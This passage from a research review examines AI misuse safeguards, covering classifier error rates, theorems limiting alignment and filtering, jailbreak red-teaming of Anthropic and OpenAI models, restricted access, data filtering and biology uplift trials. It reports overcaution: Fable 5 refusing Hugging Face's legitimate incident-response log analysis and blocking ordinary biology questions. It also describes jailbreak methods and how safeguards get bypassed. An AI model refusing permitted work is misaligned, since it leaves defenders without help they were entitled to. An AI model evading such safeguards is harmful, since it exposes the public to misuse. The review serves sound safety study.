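| Other requests | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

Only about one flag in a hundred is correct. Whether that matters depends on what the service does with the flags. If it blocks the flagged requests, it refuses one innocent request in a thousand, which many companies would accept. If it reported every flagged user to the police, about 99% of its reports would be wrong. Having staff review each flag for ten minutes would take about 1,700 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

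A second check on the flagged requests could help a lot if its errors were independent of the first's. If it were also equally accurate, it would leave 98 destructive requests and about 10 innocent ones flagged. But the innocent requests that the first classifier wrongly flagged are likely to be unusual, such as those from toxicologists or crime novelists, and the second could easily flag them too.

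AI as Normal Technology suggests judging whole accounts rather than single requests. An account may contain hundreds of requests, and their purpose can become clear after an attack. This should make it easier to identify repeat offenders, and the fear of prosecution may deter others. The approach is less useful against someone who needs to succeed only once.

The single miss in the table also looks less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing accounts after a few flagged requests is therefore an important safeguard, at least if attackers can't easily open new ones.

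### The least careful developer

These safeguards protect only the models that have them, so if one developer releases a capable model with weak protection, attackers can use that one. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that attackers can also split the work between a well-protected model and a weaker, less protected one, and achieve far more than with either alone.

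Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. Governments can control that physical bottleneck, though at enormous cost. AI has no equivalent, because the core techniques are widely known. In May 2026 they estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. They argue that effective restrictions would have to cover open-weight models and eventually what researchers may publish, and that the effort would be better spent making society harder to damage.

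Even a delay of a few months could be valuable. That is long enough to repair many software flaws if the people who run hospitals and power grids get early access to the best models and use it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help in the short run. Much less can be done in a few months about biological attacks, so one careless release of a model that could help with them would matter more. Some governments also want AI for destructive purposes, so not every gap in the restrictions is due to carelessness.

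### Two theorems about safeguards

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied behaviour that training makes rare but doesn't remove. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. They score every sentence from −1 to +1 for a behaviour such as politeness. Training reduces the weight of the bad source, so the model rarely produces text like it.

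One theorem treats a language model as a mixture of a good source of text and a bad one. If the bad source keeps any weight at all, and its text remains distinguishable from the good source's, then some input will make the model behave almost as badly as the bad source. Reducing that weight increases the length of input that the theorem guarantees will work, but only logarithmically, so each thousandfold reduction adds the same length. Standing instructions to behave well also increase the guaranteed length, as does generating several answers and choosing the best, but neither removes the problem.

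In an experiment by Wolf and colleagues, a few sentences were enough to stop a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 from behaving agreeably. Nobody knows how to separate a real model into a good and a bad source of behaviour, so they used a specially trained model as a stand-in for the bad one.

The theorem has important limits:

- It doesn't apply to behaviour that has been removed completely. A model that never learned how to make a certain poison can't be talked into explaining it.
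- It assumes that the model's weights are fixed and that the user's text reaches it. A separate classifier could block that text first, and other methods can change the model's internal activity as it runs.
- It is about the next sentence. A rude sentence is much easier to produce than a long and correct plan for an attack.
- Real models may not be mixtures of this kind.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. They assumed that some cryptographic puzzles can't be solved without a set amount of computation, and proved that some models then have harmful inputs that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The speed condition is realistic because companies want filters to be cheap to run.

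Their result for outputs also covers filters that run for longer than the model. They proved that some models have harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. This is possible because the harm in an output can itself be hard to compute. They give the example of a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

Ball and colleagues prove that such models exist by constructing them specially. They acknowledge that the models are contrived, but note that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves used a seemingly theoretical flaw to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The theorems therefore deserve to be taken seriously, but they don't show how often filters on ordinary models fail. They also assume that the filter can't examine the model's internal workings.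 Developers can examine their own models, so the results are more discouraging for an outside regulator or customer.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested filters on a range of existing models. Harmful output fell with more filtering but levelled off above zero every time. They identified harmful output by keywords, a method that can misclassify a warning as an instruction, so their result is weak evidence that filtering cannot eliminate harmful output.

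### "Never" and "rarely enough"

The claim that AI can be kept from destructive uses can mean either that such uses never happen or that they happen rarely enough. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) addresses the first meaning. It proves that if a model can produce any possible text, a filter can block everything forbidden and allow everything else only if some algorithm can always decide what is forbidden. No such algorithm exists for some rules about what a text means or does, such as what a program will do when run. A filter could still stop all forbidden outputs by blocking everything, but then the model would be useless.

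Some narrower guarantees are possible. Software outside the model can perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions if it sees every action an agent is about to take and can block any of them. It could reliably stop an agent at a waterworks from opening a particular valve, but the agent might still do harm in a way nobody thought to list.

The proof by Amer and colleagues doesn't show that errors are common, and they recommend that rules state an acceptable error rate for a given kind of use and attacker. Similarly, the theorem of Wolf and colleagues rules out a guarantee based on making bad behaviour rare, but not a low rate of successful attacks. The context argument also implies that a useful general-purpose model can't be kept from ever helping criminals, since a model that writes emails will write some for them.

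The arguments for optimism support at most the claim that destructive uses can be kept sufficiently rare. Removing dangerous knowledge, checking identities and adding independent layers of protection can all reduce the number of successful attacks, but not to zero. LeCun and Zador's argument gives some reason to expect autonomous attacks to be rare, but no reason to expect people to misuse AI rarely. Careless developers make even keeping attacks rare difficult, because one company's low error rate does little good if attackers can use a careless developer's model instead.

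How often safeguards can acceptably fail depends on the harm. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year. With three independent safeguards that each miss 5%, one attempt would succeed about every eight years. If the safeguards always failed together, 50 would succeed each year. Limiting phishing to 50 successful emails a year would be a remarkable achievement, but even one success every eight years would be catastrophic if the attempts were to engineer a pandemic.

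## Tests of the safeguards that developers use

Developers test a safeguard by measuring the share of attacks it stops, the hours an expert needs to get past it, the innocent requests it blocks and the computing power it uses. They can't directly measure how rare destructive use is, because nobody can count every serious attempt to misuse a model. The test results improved a great deal between early 2025 and late 2026, but they depend heavily on who was attacking, and many of the best ones come from the companies that sell the models.

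### Refusal training

After pre-training, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. They typically collect harmful requests and similar harmless ones, have the model answer them, and reward safe answers while penalising both dangerous help and needless refusals. A second model can search for jailbreaks to use in adversarial training.

OpenAI tests this layer with its other protections switched off. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report from September, attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and computer attacks. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training, because a model can learn to recognise a familiar attacker without becoming more robust to others. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its computer-attack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

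Developers make such prompts unusually hard, so this doesn't mean that 8.5% of real attacks succeed. The comparison probably also makes Astra look better than it should against earlier GPT models, because OpenAI's attackers wrote the fixed set specifically to defeat those models.

Another of OpenAI's tests uses an attacker that reads each answer and adjusts its next message. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help across a set number of attempts. Astra again did better than its predecessors, but refusal training is still weakest against persistent attackers. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found the same pattern in two models from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Automated attackers tried to get help with 7,826 harmful aims, and a panel of three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both models resisted most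 attacks. Disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted as they went.

### Misuse classifiers

Anthropic's best-known classifiers start from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to block and which to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company uses these rules to generate many artificial examples, varies those examples, and adds a large pool of harmless material so that the classifiers learn what not to block. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway. When a new threat emerges, staff can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

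The first version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real requests, about one in 260, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes its successor. Testers also found that the first version's answer classifier could miss harm that was clear only to someone who had read the question.

Getting past the classifiers often made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another, so an attacker might get a wrong answer. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

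Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the request classifier with one that reads the answer together with the question. This was more robust but used 50% more computation than the old design. They then split the work into two stages. A check that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there only triggers the second check.

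In the final version, the lightweight check is a linear probe. As a model writes, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the conversation looks. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

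The probe's training examples carry one label for a whole conversation, but dangerous conversations often begin innocently, so the probe could learn to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm score was highest. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger the probe.

The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combined the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination did better than either part alone because the two make fairly different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agreed with each other more closely than either did with the probe. This is a small, measured example of how layers help most when they fail in different circumstances.

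The best probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks succeed when tested on a stored collection of about 7,000 exchanges with human attackers. Stored attacks can't adapt, so Anthropic also paid people to attack the systems live. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a class of dangerous requests, and the test used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

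| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries | Relative computing cost | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

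The clearest result is the saving in computing costs. If the older design still added about 23% to those costs, the final one would add less than 1%. The refusal rate fell to 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, from 0.073% in Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design. Anthropic instead compares the new rate with the original 0.38%, which makes the improvement look larger.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries. At the older design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none by luck about one time in nine. Stronger evidence is that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, and that the one high-risk method took 30 hours to find.

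Participants in the bounty programme aren't the strongest attackers, however. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

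### How long an expert needs

AISI's most useful measure is the time its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, AISI found that one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier, for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government said the time rose from minutes to several hours. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

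Protection was also very uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), reported that getting past the safeguards took about five hours for help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers had evidently put their effort into the requests they feared most. Davies also found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models, so a more capable model won't necessarily be harder to jailbreak.

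The trend in 2026 is less clear. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for computer attacks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to the security firm Penligent, which cites OpenAI's safety report. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks that the model carried out as an agent, and apparently didn't make it any worse at hacking. A loss of accuracy like the one Cunningham and colleagues measured would have been a second line of defence. OpenAI blocked these jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected that further searching would find similar ones.

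The time an expert takes to get past a safeguard isn't a direct measure of how long a criminal would take, because AISI's testers often get help that no criminal would have. For an earlier test of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute models with some protections removed, prototypes, and access to its monitoring system's private reasoning. It also switched off some enforcement. An outsider would have to work without this help while trying not to lose their account. But someone who spends seven hours finding a jailbreak can pass it to people who couldn't have found it themselves, and it will keep working until the developer notices.

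### Restricted access

A developer can also limit who can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. About 40 organisations had access by early May, including the 12 members of the Project Glasswing partnership, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

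People who can't access a model can't jailbreak it, so the main question about this safeguard is how long the advantage lasts. Anthropic had expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to those of Mythos. Within about a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was outperforming Mythos on a range of security exercises. The public version of GPT-5.5 had strict safeguards, so attackers didn't get the same abilities that quickly, but keeping Mythos private gained much less time than Anthropic had planned for.

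On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms as a compromise. Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. This limits attackers to what the weaker model can offer while still giving innocent users a decent answer. Anthropic reported that the weaker model stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions.

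The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's hacking tests when nobody was trying to evade them. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. More than 1,000 hours of paid attacks produced no universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in brief initial testing.

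Three days after the launch, the American government barred foreign nationals from using both models. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Restricted access depends on knowing who the users are, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July.

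In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the bypass had revealed nothing special, because weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but others can check it, since many of those models are public. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more ordinary programming. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a separate case, in which a hacker claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch. Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak.

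These disputes are partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Severity therefore depends on what other tools are available. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, but would score zero now that every scanner detects it. This seems a sensible way to judge extra danger, though it also means that a jailbreak can become less severe because attackers can do more harm without it.

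The safeguards' caution affected biology users most. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions, so people asking about symptoms or laboratory results often got answers from a weaker model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that made these switches to a weaker model about 85% less frequent in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still switched, which made Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development. The earlier classifiers that refused one request in 2,000 guarded a narrow set of weapons topics. Low refusal rates are much harder to achieve with classifiers like Fable 5's, which covered whole fields in which legitimate and dangerous work overlap.

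Anthropic kept the two-part arrangement for its next release. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes them as one model with different levels of safeguards.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a chosen topic from the training text and trains a model from scratch on the rest.

The main experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained several models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, which the University of Oxford (2025) describes as up to 25,000 papers on subjects such as virology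 and bioweapons. Earlier methods, which train a finished model to resist, had struggled to last more than a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

That result is strong but leaves a large gap, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. An agent with web access may therefore find the information its developer filtered out. Filtering works best for material that is hard to find elsewhere.

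Filtering may also work less well for other kinds of model. In October 2026 AISI examined filtering in open-weight protein models and found that it was effective and selective, but that its effects wouldn't necessarily last through further training.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data probably protects better against biological misuse than against hacking. Much of what a poisoner or bioterrorist needs is specific facts, which a model can't easily work out if it has never read them. Hacking draws heavily on general programming and patient reasoning, which developers want to improve, and a model that understands software very well can discover flaws without having read about attacks. In either field, a smarter model may need fewer of the facts that were removed.

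### Models that anyone can download

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because users can leave out the classifiers and account checks. The results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that users can also undo refusal training with fairly little further training. An attacker may not need to retrain the model at all, since Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

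Some models have little protection to remove. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards didn't block work on exploits or attacks, and it helped with both.

How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are. AISI found in 2026 that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

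Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the leading American models further but did not close it. TechInformed reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps are harder, so the difference in step counts understates the remaining gap.

A good safeguard on a closed model therefore keeps a given level of hacking skill from determined attackers for about half a year. A similar delay would help much less against biological weapons, where much depends on whether the developers of open models filter their data.

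### When safeguards stopped the defender

After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff needed to find out quickly what the intruder had accessed. They planned to have AI models read the log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting a large volume of real attack commands and malicious code.

When Hugging Face was investigating an attack, the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Fortune (2026), citing a later report by the company, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

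Anthropic's published rules list log analysis and incident response among the harmless uses that Fable 5 should allow, so the refusals were probably errors caused by a deliberately wide safety margin. The company had widened that margin about two weeks earlier in response to the Amazon report, and had warned that the change would block more innocent work. Nobody has shown that this change caused the refusals, but it made such errors more likely.

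The programmer Simon Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting security. It is only one incident, and Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to cope because it had expert staff and the hardware to run a large model. The switch also helped by keeping stolen passwords in the log on the company's own systems. A hospital in the same position might have had no alternative and lost days while the intruder was still inside its systems.

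Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. It didn't conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. Verified access to less restricted models would also help, but only if the defender had enrolled beforehand. Until verified access is widespread, some defenders will rely on the same weakly protected open models that attackers can use, so restricting those models would hinder defenders as well as attackers.

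## Trials of whether AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks

Blocking a dangerous request prevents harm only if the answer would have helped. Researchers measure this help, called uplift, in trials with people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify a study's design, what it estimated, or whether AI improved or worsened people's performance. An uplift figure therefore means little unless you know who took part and what they had to do.

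### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble a possible attacker in some way, most often novices, and ideally assign them at random to two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use AI models. Researchers need the group without AI because textbooks and websites already contain a lot of dangerous information, so someone who succeeds with AI might have succeeded without it.

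Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial needs a substitute task, such as exam questions, a written plan that specialists mark, or laboratory work that requires similar skills but uses harmless materials. The people who score the results shouldn't know which group a participant was in.

Keeping the comparison group away from AI is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours or pick up AI's answers from each other. Either would make AI look less useful than it is. A bonus for good results makes people try harder, but also gives them a reason to cheat.

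Choosing participants is another problem, because bioterrorists don't volunteer for studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a paper from a small pilot study, describes a truly representative sample as probably impossible.

### Written and computer-based tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, with AI for some and without it for others. The other 47 could program and typically did one longer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those with AI could use several models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

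With AI, average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had ample time, so the comparison may favor the novices.

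The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. In molecular biology, for example, AI alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The main exception was a general exam on which novices with AI beat every model, but a few participants had found its questions posted online.

AI made no clear difference on one task, a virology design problem on which participants scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper removed most of AI's advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

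### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received training in safety and in using AI, but none in biology. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. Together, these tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

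Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the misuse classifiers switched off. The other 76 participants had the internet with AI blocked. They chose the main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, and so did five without it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result, and it surprised most of them. The forecasters included 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions.

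| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who presumably knew the work best, overestimated the novices most.

### Reading "no significant effect"

The trial could not rule out that AI made a difference, because so few people finished that a handful of different outcomes could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

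More detailed measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had fixed in advance. The evidence fits a small benefit from the models of mid-2025 and makes a very large one unlikely.

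Newer models might do better. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on a study of the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. Part of the DNA task was desk work, in which participants had to choose the right materials from a list. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle.

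The notebooks, however, show that many of the 56 had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones, and that in their final attempt only 29 used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about double the 21% rate among all 56. Some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill therefore began with a wrong choice of materials or method, and the models had frequently given incorrect advice.

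The 41% may overstate how well everyone else would do, because people who got the desk work right may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial could well show more uplift.

### Knowing and doing

The two trials used models from about the same period, yet one found a large effect and the other didn't. Around that time, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One of METR's staff helped to run the laboratory trial. Exam questions like these already describe the problem in the right technical terms, whereas a novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether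 the advice makes sense.

The way participants used AI was also part of the problem. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show movements that are hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

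Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down or teach, and many people see it as the main barrier between a novice with a chatbot and a biological weapon. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the term covers abilities that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They consider inexperience a weak defence because US universities award over 130,000 biology degrees a year.

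The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected, but fewer than 7% finished all three core tasks. Individual skills seem easier to learn than doing several difficult things correctly in sequence. A determined attacker could also spend longer than the trial's eight weeks of half-days, take a course or recruit someone with a degree.

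The gap between knowledge and practice should be much smaller for computer attacks, because the weapon is text that a model can write and test. The laboratory result is therefore a poor guide to hacking. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed people who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour hacking contest, while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges. This design can compare people using AI with AI working alone, but measuring how much AI helps people would also require a comparable group working without it.

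### What a large effect would mean

Better answers to biology questions don't necessarily lead to more successful attacks. If AI triples someone's chance of writing a sound plan and changes nothing else, it triples their chance of carrying out the attack. But if they can't manage one of the later steps, their chance stays at zero. The effect would be much more serious for someone who could already do everything except the planning.

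Even the laboratory trial covered only part of what an attacker would need to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. Participants also had no reason to hide what they were doing. All of this made the work easier than a real attempt, so a high success rate would not have shown that novices could build a weapon.

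Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. They would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. They evidently expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to increase the danger by much less than five times. These are judgements about an event with few precedents, and the same forecasters had just overestimated the laboratory result. The estimates also cover accidental releases, which AI help for attackers might not affect.

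### Developers' trials and the newest models

Developers can test how people perform with a model before releasing it, but these trials tend to be small. In its June 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates used a version without the usual safeguards and three others had only the internet. The company reported significant uplift. But the comparison group had only three people, so one unusually weak performance would make up a third of its results.

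In another exercise, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in obtaining and producing the agent. Every plan had critical gaps. This fits the larger trials, where AI helped more with written work than with practical work.

Anthropic also asked six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, to spend 16 hours designing a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. When the company ran the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the plant-disease specialists did slightly better, though Anthropic says the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart. With so few teams, the rankings mean little. The similar scores suggest that AI can make up for much of a team's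 lack of specialist knowledge in written work, but measuring how much would require a comparison with teams that didn't use AI.

Results from small trials can also vary erratically between models. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview, reports that participants' virology plans had an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview may well have been more helpful, but it would be surprising if Opus 4.6 had really been less helpful than Opus 4.5.

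Much of the human evidence on Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, consists of experts' ratings of the model's help. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. These ratings record the experts' opinions of the help and don't measure how much worse they would have done without it.

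Anthropic also observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others included them in their plans. AI may therefore be more dangerous when used by someone with training than the novice trials suggest. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects these trials to be considerably harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

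In August 2026 Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology. It was more guarded in its September report, writing that it was hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training build known weapons. The company applies protections as if it could. This precaution is sensible given the uncertainty, but it is weaker evidence of uplift than a large randomised trial would be.

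OpenAI's newest tests focus on what the model can do alone, rather than how much it helps people. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests from November that measure how well the model performs tasks such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments or running a simulated laboratory.

Large trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. The trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. METR proposes a large trial about every six months, to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each model still predict what people can do with its help. If a trial gave a worrying result, the developer of a hosted model could tighten its safeguards, but the result would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

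## Reports of people using AI to do harm

Trials measure what people could do with AI's help. Developers and security agencies also publish reports of misuse they have caught, mostly computer attacks.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group with about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

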